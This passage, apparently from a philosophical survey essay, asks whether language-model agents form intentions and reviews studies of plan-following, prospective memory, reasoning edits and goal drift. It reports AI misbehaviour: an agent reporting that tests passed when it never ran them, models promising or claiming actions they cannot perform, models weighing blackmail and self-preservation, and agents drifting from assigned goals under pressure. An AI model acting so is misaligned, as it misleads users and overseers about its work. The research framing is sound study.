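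The comparison with the impostor, however, omits that her resolve to operate is not part of the role and would survive if she got bored with playing a surgeon. An agent with no resolve apart from its role would keep its plan only as long as the role required. Shanahan and colleagues compare dialogue agents to performers in improvised theatre. A performer who has announced that she is leaving at dawn will usually leave, but may stay if the scene turns into a love story. Likewise, an agent might keep its plan while its log reads like the work of a careful engineer, but drop it once the log fills with abandoned tasks, even though nothing about the client has changed.

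That would be a failure of stability. An experimenter could test for it by adding irrelevant signs of carelessness to the log. If the agent kept its plan anyway, and also passed the tests for guidance and filtering, it would be hard to say what a plan has that the role lacked, without rejecting functionalism in general.

### The author behind the text

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, gave an early account of how a model might play the part of a planner. Andreas claims that a model predicting a text sometimes forms a rough representation of the beliefs, desires and intentions of its likely author, and that this representation affects what the model writes next, as the author's own intentions would. The evidence comes from models up to GPT-3 and is now mainly of historical interest, but the idea is still useful.

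Andreas illustrates this with an imaginary encyclopedia. One third of its authors believe one set of statements, one third believe another set, and the rest believe both sets, even where they contradict each other. He generated 10,000 articles of ten statements each, without labelling the authors, and trained a small network on them. About a third of the articles the network then wrote fitted each type of author. A probe of its internal state at the fifth token identified the type with 98 per cent accuracy. When Andreas fixed the starting state at the average for the first type, the network produced that type's statements 89 per cent of the time.

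The network as a whole had no consistent view of its small world, yet it could write as any of the authors. On this account, the intentions belong to an author whom the model infers. That fits the role-play argument, but it also means something inside the model corresponds to the role and has effects. Andreas reports another study in which researchers edited a model's representation of a beaker to mark it as empty. The model then never wrote an instruction to pour the beaker out.

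In a coding agent's run, the model wrote much of the text it reads. When it reads the entry about the client, it infers that the author intends to update the client, and continues as that author would. If the inferred state stays the same from call to call and functions as an intention, the planning theory gives no reason to disqualify it because of how it arose, even though people don't usually discover their intentions by reading their own notes.

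A shared task list is more of a problem because several agents write on it. A model that treated all the entries as one author's might infer someone like the encyclopedia's third type, who intends both to keep the old interface and to delete it. To avoid this, the model would have to track which agent planned what.

### Borrowed purpose

A calendar can remind someone to go to the dentist on Thursday, and a more advanced one might also book her a taxi, but the intention to see the dentist is still hers. According to the borrowed-purpose argument, the coding agent's task list is the same kind of tool with more steps. Every entry is there because the user wants to move the service, and the list would lose its point if she changed her mind. Shanahan and colleagues say that a dialogue agent acts but doesn't act *for itself*. Shanahan denies that the agent even has a desire to help the user.

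But as the employee filing a report for her manager showed, borrowing a purpose doesn't rule out intention. The comparison helps the coding agent only if it *adopts* the user's plan, and being given a plan is not enough for that. Imagine two employees whose manager hands them both the plan for the migration. One puts it in a drawer and asks every morning what to do next. The other adopts it, and three things show this:

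- She works out steps that the plan doesn't mention, and turns down other work that would get in the way.
- She follows the purpose of the plan and not just its wording. If she learns that the client already works with the new database, she crosses the update off, whereas a calendar will remind you of an appointment even if the dentist has retired.
- She gives it up for the right people. She will drop the update if her manager cancels it, but not because a stranger has left a note on her desk.

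The last of these is particularly demanding for a language-model agent, because its context mixes the user's instructions with text from other sources. If text from any of those sources could make the agent drop the update, whoever wrote to it last would control its plan.

None of this requires the employee to want the service moved. A sceptic may reply that she must want something, such as her salary or her manager's good opinion, and that a system with no desires can't adopt anything. This objection would be decisive on the desire-belief model, but it is much weaker if an intention is a separate kind of state, as Bratman holds. An experimenter can test whether a plan is stable, guides action and filters options without knowing why the agent adopted it.

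### Talking about intentions anyway

Many people who work with agents would prefer not to take a position on any of this. They can adopt the intentional stance, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett, in a passage Shanahan quotes, describes as interpreting something's behaviour "as if it were a rational agent". An engineer might say that the coding agent intends to update the client because assuming this helps her predict its next commands better than anything she knows about its weights. If the agent stops early, the way its developers trained it may be a better explanation. She can switch between the two kinds of explanation without deciding whether the agent has a mind.

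This position is sensible, but it doesn't make the evidence less important. Shanahan points out that describing a system in this way creates expectations about it. Nobody expects to discuss the weather with a thermostat because I say it "thinks" it's too cold, but if I say that ChatGPT thinks Carlos Alcaraz is the Wimbledon champion, you would expect to be able to talk to it about tennis. Saying that the coding agent intends to update the client creates an expectation that the agent will still follow the plan after an interruption. If it usually doesn't, the description is misleading even for practical purposes, and the second agent would be unwise to rely on it.

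The pragmatic position also does little to settle whether the two agents *share* an intention. An engineer might find it useful to describe them as working together, but a reductive account of shared intention requires each agent to have an intention, and the usefulness of the description doesn't establish that.

### Changing the entry

Each sceptical argument implies something about how an agent will behave if someone tampers with its plan. Suppose an experimenter stops the coding agent between two calls, then either changes "after the migration" to "before the migration", deletes the entry, or keeps the wording but marks the entry as another agent's task.

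| If the entry is | Altered entry | Deleted entry | Entry under another agent's name |
|---|---|---|---|
| A map | The agent follows it until the code or an error message points the other way | The agent updates the client only if something else, such as a failing test, brings the matter up | The agent uses it as before, since a map is just as useful whoever drew it |
| A line in a role | The agent follows it if the character could plausibly have written it | The agent writes another plausible plan, which may vary from run to run | The agent does whatever the character would do about a colleague's task |
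| The user's reminder | The agent follows it even if this breaks the service that the user wants to keep working | The agent does nothing about the client | The agent carries it out anyway, as a calendar would |

An agent that had adopted the user's plan should behave differently from a calendar in the first two cases. It should notice that updating the client too early would break the service, and if the entry disappeared, it should be able to work out from the user's request that the client still needs an update. The experimenter would also need to remove other clues, such as a failing test, that could remind the agent of the update.

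If the agent follows the altered entry, the result is harder to interpret. If the agent as a whole has intentions, and they are partly in the record, then changing the record changes the intention, and the agent should follow it. On Andreas's account, the model would infer an author who had always meant to update the client first, and would continue as that author. The agent might not follow the entry on either account, since Claude sometimes disowned words that Anthropic's researchers had inserted into its responses.

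The most important test for shared intention is changing the name on the entry. If the first agent and a colleague intend their plans to mesh, the first agent should leave the update to the colleague but keep the old interface running until the update is done. A calendar wouldn't lead it to do this, and a map would give it no reason to. But an agent playing a considerate colleague would do the same, so the experimenter would have to repeat the test with a log that makes the character look inconsiderate, and check whether the agent still keeps the interface running.

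## Do written plans guide what agents later do?

Suppose the first coding agent writes "update the client after the migration" in its plan and later does so. If the agent as a whole has intentions, the entry helped cause the update, and a different entry should have led to a different action. If models contain only competing tendencies, as Williams suspects, the entry should make the update more likely, but the agent should often do something else instead. On the sceptical view, the entry may predict the update without causing it, or it may affect the agent only as a reminder or a line in an actor's part would.

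Most studies compare what agents planned with what they did. Fewer change a plan to see whether the agent's actions change too, which tests more directly whether plans guide actions.

### Plans and logs from real coding sessions

The largest comparison is *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026). It covers 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents, mostly Claude Code, on their own projects. A session can leave a stated plan and a final report to the user, both written by the agent, and a log of tool calls recorded by the scaffold. The researchers could recover both a plan and a log from 2,646 sessions.

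To compare sentences with commands, they sorted both into six types of action: reading, writing, executing, using the network, managing tasks or sub-agents, and everything else. They then measured how far the log departed from the plan:

Div(P, L) = 1 − LCS(P, L) / |P|

P is the plan, L is the log, and |P| is the number of planned steps. LCS is the length of the longest series of steps that occurs in the same order in both, even if other steps come between them. Suppose the plan is read, write, execute and the log is read, execute, write. The longest shared series has two steps, either read and write or read and execute, so the divergence is 1 − 2/3, or 0.33.

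The average across the 2,646 sessions was 0.357, close to this example, but individual sessions ranged from 0 to 1. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also counted a planned type of action as abandoned if it never appeared in the log. By that count, agents abandoned an average of 27.7 per cent of their planned steps.

Because the measure sorts actions into only six types, it counts an agent that plans to edit the client but edits a test file instead as following its plan, since both are writing. Long logs also make accidental matches likely. A log that repeats read, write, execute three times contains those steps in every possible order, and the median session had 59 actions but only six planned steps. Agents may therefore have departed from their plans more than the average suggests. They could also have departed less, because a language model extracted the plans from the agents' prose and may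 have added steps. When the researchers checked a sample by hand, they judged that the text did not state 33 of the 171 extracted steps.

A more basic problem is that the measure doesn't distinguish sensible revision from neglect. An agent that drops a step because it has become unnecessary gets a higher divergence score, although a good planner would drop it too. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that divergence did not predict whether developers later changed the agent's code (odds ratio 1.00, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.74 to 1.35). Many departures may have been harmless, or the measure may be too coarse to separate harmless departures from harmful ones.

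It is also unclear which text is the plan. In 535 sessions, the agent left both a structured task list and plans in prose, and the average F1 between them was only 0.275. F1 combines the shares of each plan's steps that appear in the other, and runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for complete agreement. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich explain that agents typically write the task list early, in the terms of the user's request, and the prose later, after reading the code. "Update the client" and "open the settings file, then change the address" could both belong to one plan. Plans as Bratman describes them are hierarchical in this way, so the low figure isn't good evidence that agents have conflicting intentions. But it does mean a researcher who used only the task lists would get a different figure for divergence.

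### Reports that lean towards the plan

Suchman's claim that people make their actions look planned when they describe them afterwards is one that these sessions can test. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich asked whether each final report was closer to the plan or to the log:

Rep = LCS(R, P) / |R| − LCS(R, L) / |R|

R is the series of actions the report describes. The result is positive if more of the report fits the plan than fits the log. Across 2,327 sessions, the median was exactly zero, so reports did not generally favour the plan. But the result rose as agents departed further from their plans (rank correlation 0.55), and when they had departed furthest, their reports tended to resemble the plan more than the log.

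Part of this relationship follows from the definitions. If divergence is zero, the log contains the whole plan in order, so it also contains any series of steps that the report shares with the plan, and Rep can't be positive. Rep can be positive only when the log departs from the plan. Even then it doesn't have to be, so the finding is still evidence about how agents write reports.

Agents' reports are poor evidence that an agent followed its plan. They covered about one action in eleven. In one report, an agent claimed that all tests had passed, but the log showed that it had only searched through the test files and never run them. If the coding agent reports that it updated the client after the migration, an engineer needs to check the log.

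### Keeping steps in order

A stricter test is whether agents carry out their own steps in order. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three models write a plan and then work in an ordinary agent loop, with the plan in the context but nothing enforcing it. A run passed only if every step the checker could score appeared in the declared order, though the agent could take other actions in between.

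The share of runs that passed ranged from 12.1 per cent, for Gemma-4-26B repairing software faults, to 67.9 per cent, for DeepSeek-V4 using websites. Longer plans did worse:

| Task and model | All plans | 4–5 steps | 6–7 steps | 8–10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks in a text game (ALFWorld), Gemma-4-26B | 21.5% | 49.6% | 4.8% | 0.0% |
| Software repair (SWE-bench Verified), Qwen3.6-35B | 23.5% | 22.3% | 13.6% | 5.9% |
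| Websites (WebArena), DeepSeek-V4 | 67.9% | 68.7% | 64.1% | 45.0% |

When one missed step fails the whole plan, pass rates will fall as plans get longer, even if the plan's influence stays constant. An agent with an 85 per cent chance of carrying out each step in order will complete 52 per cent of four-step plans but only 27 per cent of eight-step plans. Gemma's decline on household tasks was much steeper. Its pass rate for plans of four or five steps implies a chance of about 86 per cent per step, at which it would pass about 36 per cent of plans of six or seven steps. It actually passed 4.8 per cent. The longer plans may have been for harder tasks, but the figures are also consistent with a plan losing influence as the run goes on.

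Oota and colleagues also built programs that enforce a plan's structure, much as Claude Code holds back a task until an earlier one is finished. Success rose from 48 to 92 per cent on the household tasks and from 36 to 44 per cent on software repair. This suggests that structure is useful, but when a program enforces the order, a match between plan and action is no evidence that the model was following its plan. Order was also not the only difference, since the method that did best on household tasks carried out several candidate plans and kept the most promising run.

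### Acting at the right moment

The client update also has to wait for the migration. Carrying out an intention at the right later moment, while busy with something else, takes what psychologists call prospective memory. *PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) adapts a test of this ability in people, a board game called Virtual Week, for language-model agents.

The agent goes through a simulated week of 80 steps. At each step it reads a short scene, such as making breakfast, and chooses one of three ordinary activities to continue the day. It can also select actions from a menu that includes tasks due now, tasks due later and decoys. A task may depend on the time, such as taking medicine at nine in the evening, or on an event, such as booking an appointment when a slot opens. The scene doesn't show the clock, the agent's email or nine other sources, so the agent has to decide when to check them.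 Users cancel or reschedule some tasks, and announce others a day or more in advance.

Liu and Gabriel score the whole week with one formula:

Set-F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP counts the due actions the agent selected, FP the actions it selected when they were not due, and FN the due actions it missed. Suppose three actions are due. An agent that selects two of them and nothing else scores 4 / (4 + 0 + 1) = 0.8 on that step. One that selects one of them and one decoy scores 2 / (2 + 1 + 2) = 0.4. An agent therefore can't score well by selecting everything or by waiting forever.

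The researchers compared a plain agent with one that kept a to-do ledger. The ledger stayed in the context, and the agent rewrote it at every step with each task's cue and status. Another version let the agent switch on a periodic reminder to check the hidden sources.

| Across eight models | Plain agent | To-do ledger | Optional reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average Set-F1 | 60.0% | 62.8% | 65.1% |
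| Actions selected when not due | 199 | 134 | 178 |
| Tasks carried over from an earlier day | 44.6% | 37.5% | 50.0% |
| Tasks that the user had changed | 37.5% | 41.7% | 44.4% |

The paper's abstract reports a best result of 65.1 per cent, from a GPT-5.4 agent. The tables show that 65.1 per cent is the average of all eight models with the optional reminder. GPT-5.4 scored 79.1 per cent in that setup, the highest score of any model in any setup.

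The ledger helped mainly by stopping agents from acting at the wrong time. It reduced such errors by about a third and raised the scores of six models, but it lowered the scores of GPT-5.3-Codex and Mistral Large. Agents with the ledger also completed 21 of the 56 tasks carried over from an earlier day, slightly fewer than the 25 completed by agents without it. This may be because the ledger could hold only five items and agents were instructed to keep the most urgent, so a task for Thursday was an obvious one to drop on Monday. Liu and Gabriel ran each model once per setup on the same simulated week, so differences this small may also be due to chance.

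PM-Bench is a weaker test of memory than it seems, because the menu lists the possible actions at every step. An agent that sees "Take antibiotic at breakfast" while making breakfast only needs to recognise that the task is due. Agents did much worse when the cue was hidden. When the cue appeared in a source other than the clock, even the best single-agent setup acted on time in only 15.8 per cent of cases. In one run, GPT-5.4 missed a task because it never checked the library's notices. Someone who intends to collect a book when it arrives has to find out whether it has arrived, so means-end coherence requires looking for the cue as well as acting on it.

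### A store of pending intentions

A later system, described in *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (Bei, Liu and colleagues, 2026), does much better on PM-Bench. It gives agents a separate store of pending intentions. Each record contains a goal, any condition for acting on it, whether it applies once or repeatedly, and links to the messages that support it. When something new happens, the model judges whether to act, look for more information, wait, or treat the goal as already met or withdrawn. Once the agent has acted on a one-off intention, the program removes it from the store.

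With Claude Sonnet 4.5, this raised the score from 0.522 to 0.760. Keeping intentions in the store contributed little to this gain. When Bei and colleagues made the system discard its pending intentions at every new event, the score fell by only 2.2 of the 23.8 points gained. When they replaced the linked messages with the most recent ones, Claude Haiku 4.5's score fell by 8.5 points and its rate of false alarms more than doubled. Disabling the removal of finished intentions also produced more false alarms. Agents seem to gain more from checking whether it is time to act on an intention than from storing it, although these tests don't account for the whole improvement.

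At the end of each simulated day, the benchmark's scorer also gave the two Claude models feedback that the system could turn into checks for later days. But GPT-4o's score on PM-Bench rose from 0.478 to 0.701 without this feedback, so feedback can't be the whole explanation.

Bei and colleagues also describe an intention to call an insurance desk at a set time. Two competing memory systems found the right note but proposed the call too early, when something related came up. They treated the note's relevance as a reason to act. An agent that updates the client whenever someone mentions the client would make the same mistake.

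### Promises from systems that will not run again

An agent can act later only if it is running later. A chatbot that runs only when its user writes can't keep the promise "I'll remind you tomorrow" unless it has a tool for doing so. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested how often models make such promises by giving them 293 requests for reminders, monitoring, callbacks and similar help, in setups with different tools.

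When the models had no tools and weren't told when the system would run, four open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters failed in 45.9 per cent of their replies. They promised something the system couldn't do in 37.2 per cent and claimed to have already done it in 8.7 per cent. GPT-6.1 Sol, a frontier model from OpenAI, failed in 4.4 per cent of its replies. It usually explained that it couldn't do what the user had asked.

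Someone who promises the impossible may still intend to do it, as a woman can intend to fly tomorrow if she hasn't heard that her flight is cancelled. The small models may likewise have falsely believed that they would be running the next day, but Tang and colleagues' results count against this as a full explanation. When the researchers added a plain statement that the system runs only when the user writes and can't act between messages, the small models' failure rate fell to 25.0 per cent. It should have fallen almost to zero if a false belief had been the only problem.

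The replies of models with a scheduling tool are more relevant to intention. A model that intends to send a reminder tomorrow has to call the tool before its turn ends, since it won't run again in time otherwise. A promise without the call is therefore a failure of means-end coherence, and the agent can't correct it later. The small models failed to call the tool for 7.6 per cent of the promises that needed it, once Tang and colleagues had excluded replies that mainly asked for missing details, such as the time. GPT-6.1 Sol failed to do so for 1.2 per cent. So the models usually took the necessary step when they made a promise. Telling the small models when they would run did not lower their overall failure rate in this setup.

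The 45.9 per cent figure is probably too high. Tang and colleagues used an automated checker, and human reviewers found that it often flagged replies that were refusals or questions. Even if every such disagreement counts in the models' favour, the rate is at least 31.5 per cent. About half the requests also came from templates, including the requests to remember something for next time, which produced many of the failures. The comparison with GPT-6.1 Sol is also weaker because that model served as the judge and so graded its own replies.

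The first agent's words alone are therefore a poor guide for the second coding agent. Before deleting the old interface, the second agent would do better to check whether the update is in a scheduler or a task list that a running agent will read.

### Why a match proves little

An agent may do what its plan says because it would have done the same thing without a plan. Suppose a plan entry says to update the client after the migration. That is the sensible order, so an agent with no written plan might choose it in 90 runs out of 100, and an agent guided by the entry might choose it in 95. Seeing an agent follow the entry would then be almost no evidence that the entry guided it, because that result is only 95/90, or about 1.06, times as likely if the entry guided the agent as it is if the entry had no effect.

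Now suppose an experimenter changes the entry to "update the client before the migration". If the entry guides the agent, it might update the client first in 70 runs out of 100, allowing for some in which it notices a problem. If the entry has no effect, it might do so in 10. Updating the client first is therefore seven times as likely if the entry guides the agent. These figures are invented, but the reasoning doesn't depend on them. A changed plan is informative because it recommends something the agent would otherwise be unlikely to do.

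An agent's plan may have guided it even when its actions don't match the plan. The agent may have followed the plan closely before abandoning it halfway through, and a plan may narrow an agent's choices even if the agent never completes it. If an agent ignores a plan that experimenters have altered, it may have noticed that the new plan was worse. The best experiments would therefore replace one reasonable plan with another that is about as good.

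*From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) shows that agents can go through the steps of a plan they haven't been given. The study examined 21,120 runs of the coding agent SWE-agent with four models. The agent's standard instructions contain a plan for repairing software: find the relevant code, reproduce the fault, patch it, and validate the patch. When the researchers deleted this plan, most runs with the model Devstral-small still went through all four phases, with some other actions in between, and GPT-5 mini still went through some of them. The models had probably acquired these habits in training, so an agent's actions can match the standard plan even if the written plan didn't guide them.

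### Changing the instructions

The plan did make a difference, however. Liu and colleagues removed phases, added new ones, changed their order and repeated the plan during the run.

| Change to the plan | What happened |
|---|---|
| Delete all of it | The two DeepSeek models mostly just found the code and patched it, and all four models repaired fewer faults |
| Leave out reproducing the fault | Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini did this less consistently than when they had no plan at all |
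| Put the patch before reproducing the fault | DeepSeek-V3 often went straight to the patch, but Devstral-small still reproduced the fault first |
| Repeat the plan every five steps | DeepSeek-V3 followed it more closely, and all four models repaired more faults |

The second row is good evidence that plans guide what agents do. Neither version of the prompt told the models to reproduce the fault, but they did so less often when they had a plan that left out that step. The plan therefore affected what they did even where it conflicted with their habits. It was also a bad plan, and Liu and colleagues found that an incomplete plan could do more harm than no plan.

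The reordering result is less clear. DeepSeek-V3 often skipped reproducing the fault, so going straight to the patch was consistent with both its usual behaviour and the new plan. Devstral-small, which relied heavily on reproducing faults, mostly did not follow the change. It seems to follow plans selectively and otherwise work in its usual way.

Changing a plan can also affect an agent's behavior in ways unrelated to following the plan. When the plan omitted the fault-reproduction phase, DeepSeek-R1 wrote tool calls in the wrong format in 349 cases, and many of its runs ended early. This is why the guidance test checks for a change in behavior that matches the new plan.

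All these plans came from the system prompt, so the agents were following instructions. The experiments show that a written plan can guide an agent, but the results in the table don't show whether a plan the agent wrote itself would have the same influence. Experiments on the model's own reasoning come closer to testing that.

### Editing what the model wrote

Before researchers could study long agent runs, they were already testing whether a model's stated reasoning produces its answers. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite two 2023 papers, one by Miles Turpin and colleagues and one by Tamera Lanham and colleagues, as finding that stated reasoning can diverge from the process that produces an answer. Reasoning that doesn't diverge is called faithful. More recently, researchers have changed the reasoning of agents that are choosing an action.

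*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers combined the prompt from one decision with reasoning from another, where the agent had chosen a different action. They made 396 such pairs, cutting the borrowed reasoning at about 10, 50 or 90 per cent of its length, and compared them with 396 controls in which prompt and reasoning matched. The borrowed reasoning substantially influenced which action the model preferred at that point, but less so when the model already strongly preferred the action it would eventually take.

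That pattern might look like an agent settling on an option and then resisting interference, but it could also arise because the model scores one action far above the others. The same push would then change the outcome less often, whether or not the agent has settled on anything.

*Computation, Not Memory* (2026) reports a more precise edit. After an agent had finished reasoning about what to do with a set of files, some of which were locked, the researchers changed "locked" to "unlocked", or the reverse, wherever the reasoning explicitly described one particular file. As a control, they put the same words in capital letters, which had almost no effect.

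When the file was locked, editing the reasoning to call it unlocked raised the log-probability of the command to move it by 4.2 in one model, Qwen3-8B. If these are natural logarithms, the command became about 67 times as likely. The model's most likely command still never moved the file, presumably because moving it was very improbable before the edit. In one example, the edited reasoning listed alpha.log as unlocked but then said that the agent shouldn't touch it and that report.txt was the only unlocked file, and the agent left alpha.log alone.

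The paper suggests that the action may have relied on the conclusions or plan that the edit left in place. If so, the plan had more influence than the facts meant to support it. This is some indirect evidence that plans guide action, since the researchers edited the facts and not the plan. It also raises doubt about how well such an agent would notice that its reasons had changed. If the coding agent's notes recorded that the client already worked with the new database, but its plan still included updating the client, the agent might update it needlessly.

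*Project Ariadne* (2026) proposes replacing one step of the reasoning with a step that contradicts it, then rerunning the agent from there so that the model writes all the later steps afresh. In the file example, the model could then draw a new conclusion from the altered fact. This method shows how far a changed step affects the rest of the reasoning as well as the action, whereas editing finished reasoning shows which parts the final action depends on.

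### Sentences that the model might have written

An edited plan may have little effect because the model treats it as a mistake. *Thought Branches* (2025) examined models that had to decide whether to blackmail someone or report wrongdoing. The researchers replaced sentences in the models' reasoning with text written by hand, by a different model, or by the same model in another context. They compared these edits with resampling, in which the model itself generates the passage again from the same point.

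Sentences from elsewhere had relatively small effects on how often the model went on to blackmail or report someone. Resampled sentences had much larger effects, and some types eliminated the behaviour. In the blackmail case, 64.7 per cent of handwritten edits changed the plan in the nearby text, but they had little effect on the final decision. The paper's explanation is that artificial text is unfamiliar to the model and prompts it to correct the error. Similarly, Anthropic found that Claude often disowned a word that researchers had inserted into its response.

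When an agent ignores a plan that someone else has edited, we can't conclude that its own plans have no influence. But some sentences, including statements about the model's own self-preservation, seem to have had little influence whichever method the researchers used. A model may therefore write down a motive that has almost no effect on what it does.

Resampling would suit the coding example well. An experimenter could stop the agent just before it writes its task list and let it continue many times from the same text. In some runs it will plan to update the client before the migration, and in others after. The activations are the same up to that point, and only random sampling determines which plan appears. If the runs with different plans later differ in the order of the work, the difference must come from the plan or from something the agent wrote or did as a result. The agent would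 be working from its own plan in every run, so it would have no inserted text to reject.

### How long the influence lasts

Even if a plan affects the next action, its influence may not last until the migration is over. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *Plans Fade Fast*, measured how much a plan affects a model's activations from one action to the next. They asked agents doing household tasks in a text game to write a step-by-step plan, and let them continue. Then they replayed the same run without the request for a plan or the agent's reply, and compared the activations just before each action:

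contrast = 1 − cos(h_A, h_B)

Here h_A is the list of activations with the plan present, h_B is the list without it, and cos measures how closely their directions match. A contrast of 0 means they point in the same direction.

With Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from 2024, the average contrast fell from 0.453 before the first action after the plan to 0.110 before the second. A smaller Llama model showed a similar drop. In a small exploratory test with Qwen3-32B, which writes out its reasoning before it acts, the contrast instead grew over the run and reached about 0.13.

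The drop doesn't show that Llama forgot its plan. Mehta and Datta point out that removing the plan also shortened the text and shifted the position of everything after it, and either change could affect the activations. The replay also kept the thoughts that the agent wrote before each action, and these sometimes repeated parts of the plan. By the second action, the version without the plan might therefore still contain much of the plan's content.

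A separate test measured success instead of activations. Llama-3.1-70B completed 56.7 per cent of runs with its full history, but only 22.0 per cent when the scaffold kept just the standing instructions and the four most recent messages. Keeping the plan as well made no improvement (20.7 per cent). This doesn't show that the plan was useless, because the agent had also lost its earlier observations. For example, an agent that plans to heat a mug will struggle to find one if it has no record of where it has already looked.

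Deleting the entry from a coding agent's task list mid-run may therefore leave much of the plan in place. By then, the agent may have repeated the plan in its notes, mentioned the coming client update in a code comment, and named the new database columns to fit that update.

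## Do agents keep to a plan and drop it for good reasons?

A plan that still influences an agent at the end of a long run may be one the agent should have dropped. If the first coding agent learns during the migration that another team has already updated the client, it should cross the update off its list. An agent that did the update anyway would be persistent, but its plan would not be stable in Bratman's sense.

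### When to think again

In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman (1992) distinguishes several ways new information can bear on an intention. If I come to believe I can't do what I intend, I have to reconsider, because it is irrational to intend something I believe impossible. If I find another reason for doing it, I normally have nothing to reconsider. The cases in between are harder. Bratman imagines that he has chosen the theatre over a piano concert, and then finds that the tickets cost more than he expected, or that a string quartet is playing nearby. Either discovery weakens the case for the theatre, but he denies that he must always reconsider.

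Davidson compared an intention for the future to an "interim report" on what seems desirable given present beliefs, which suggests that any relevant change of belief reopens the question. Bratman replies that reopening it takes a lot of effort, because people fit their other plans around an intention once they have it. For the man who planned to see the play, working out how the quartet would fit with dinner and the journey home might take more effort than it is worth, just as the slightly better tube took Rosie too long to assess. So it can be reasonable for him to see the play even though he would reasonably have chosen the quartet without a prior plan.

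A person can't weigh whether to reconsider a plan every time something changes, because the weighing also takes time. People mostly rely on habits of noticing some changes and ignoring others. Bratman judges these habits by their expected long-run results, and considers it reasonable to keep an intention if a reasonable habit didn't prompt the person to reconsider it. A language-model agent's habits of this kind would come largely from training, and an experimenter would need to interrupt the agent many times, in different ways, to find out what they are.

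People also drop plans without reconsidering them. Makowski (2016), in *Intention inertia and the plasticity of planning*, argues that Bratman's norm of stability needs a supplement, which he calls plasticity, mainly to cover these cases. The coding agent might likewise stop pursuing the client update without ever deciding against it.

### Weak will and stubbornness

In *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, the philosopher Richard Holton calls intentions that have to survive temptation resolutions. Someone who expects to feel lazy this evening may resolve now to work, and her resolution is partly meant to defeat the laziness when it comes. Most intentions aren't like this. *The Normative Power of Resolutions* gives the example of intending to make pizza rather than pasta for dinner. That intention also resists reconsideration, but it would be silly to call it a resolution.

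For Holton, a person is weak-willed when she is too ready to abandon a resolution because of the inclinations it was meant to defeat. The opposite failing is stubbornness. Someone who resolves to go two days without water just to see what it feels like, and is desperately thirsty after one, would be unreasonable to carry on. Holton adds that a person isn't weak-willed if she gives up because she now thinks her resolution rested on a false premise, unless temptation produced that thought as a rationalisation.

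Holton also disagrees with philosophers who think the strongest desire or intention simply wins. He believes people have a separate faculty of will-power that can hold them to a resolution against strong desires, and he cites evidence that resisting an inclination raises blood pressure and pulse. If Williams is right that features in a language model only bias its output in different directions, the view Holton rejects fits models better than his own does.

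In a later book, Holton treats a resolution as a pair of intentions, one to do something and one not to be deflected from it. *Reconsidering Resolutions* (2016) objects that temptation can undermine the second intention as easily as the first, and *Resolution and Resolve* (2023) raises a similar problem. Telling an agent to pursue a goal and ignore everything else may have the same weakness, because the instruction to ignore everything else is just more text, which later text might outweigh.

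### A fund manager under pressure

In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) tested this with a simulated investment fund. A language-model agent managed the fund, and its system prompt set one of two goals, either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Each step was one quarter, in which the agent received new money and could buy and sell shares. The stocks that served one goal were bad for the other. The agent also received emails and news articles that put pressure on it to pursue the other goal but never directly instructed it to change. Once it had begun to drift, it also received articles that praised its new strategy.

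Arike and colleagues scored goal drift, an agent's gradual departure from its assigned goal, by comparing each run with a run that had no pressure:

drift through action = φ_b − φ_e

Here φ_b is the share of the available budget that the agent put into the right stocks without pressure, and φ_e is the share under pressure. If the shares are 80 and 60 per cent, the score is 0.2. A negative result counts as zero.

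When the prompt only stated the goal, four models from 2024 drifted a good deal. Their drift scores were between 0.51 and 0.93 when the goal was profit, and between 0.25 and 0.37 when it was low emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, the more capable models, had the highest scores in the profit version. But it isn't obvious that the models gave up their goal too easily. A human manager who is told to maximise profits, and then hears from one stakeholder after another about pollution, might reasonably conclude that her employer cares about pollution too.

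A stronger prompt removed most of that doubt. It told the agent that profit was its "one and only goal" and that it should ignore emissions completely, or the reverse. This instruction significantly reduced drift in every model and left little of it, though the result doesn't show what the human counterpart achieves.

Arike and colleagues then made the task harder by giving the agent a temporary goal. It had to maximise profits until the fund reached $5 billion, notice that it had, and then switch to minimising emissions. Agents drifted more after longer temporary phases. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best by far, never drifting through action in 240 runs, even after temporary phases of more than 90,000 tokens. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps.

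The agents were also slow to sell the shares they had bought during the temporary phase. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, put nearly all its new money into the right stocks but kept many of the old ones. An agent that has changed its goal still has to deal with what it did to pursue the old one, and these agents often failed to do so.

### Taking over from a weaker agent

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. They tested Claude and Gemini both with and without "thinking", in which the model reasons at length before it acts. Their score depends only on what the fund holds at the time:

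drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in the right stocks − money in the wrong stocks) / total budget

A fund with 80 per cent of its money in the right stocks and 20 per cent in the wrong ones scores 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.2. If the agent sells all the wrong stocks and reinvests the money in the right ones, the score returns to zero.

Under direct pressure, the newer models hardly drifted in 30 steps, but GPT-4o-mini, which the researchers included for comparison, did. Its prompt told it to ignore emissions completely. In one run, it noted that the oil company Chevron had the highest expected growth but bought shares in a wind-turbine maker, citing public criticism and a need for "a more sustainable focus". This is close to Holton's weakness of will, since the reason it gave came from the pressure that its instructions were meant to defeat.

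The researchers then gave the newer models the transcript of a run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted for 30 steps, with the original instructions still at the top, and let them continue it for another ten steps. Many of the models that had not drifted in their own runs continued the drift.

| Test | Models that kept or recovered the assigned goal | Models that had trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Direct pressure towards low emissions | All the newer models | GPT-4o-mini |
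| Taking over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted | GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini | The others, to varying degrees |
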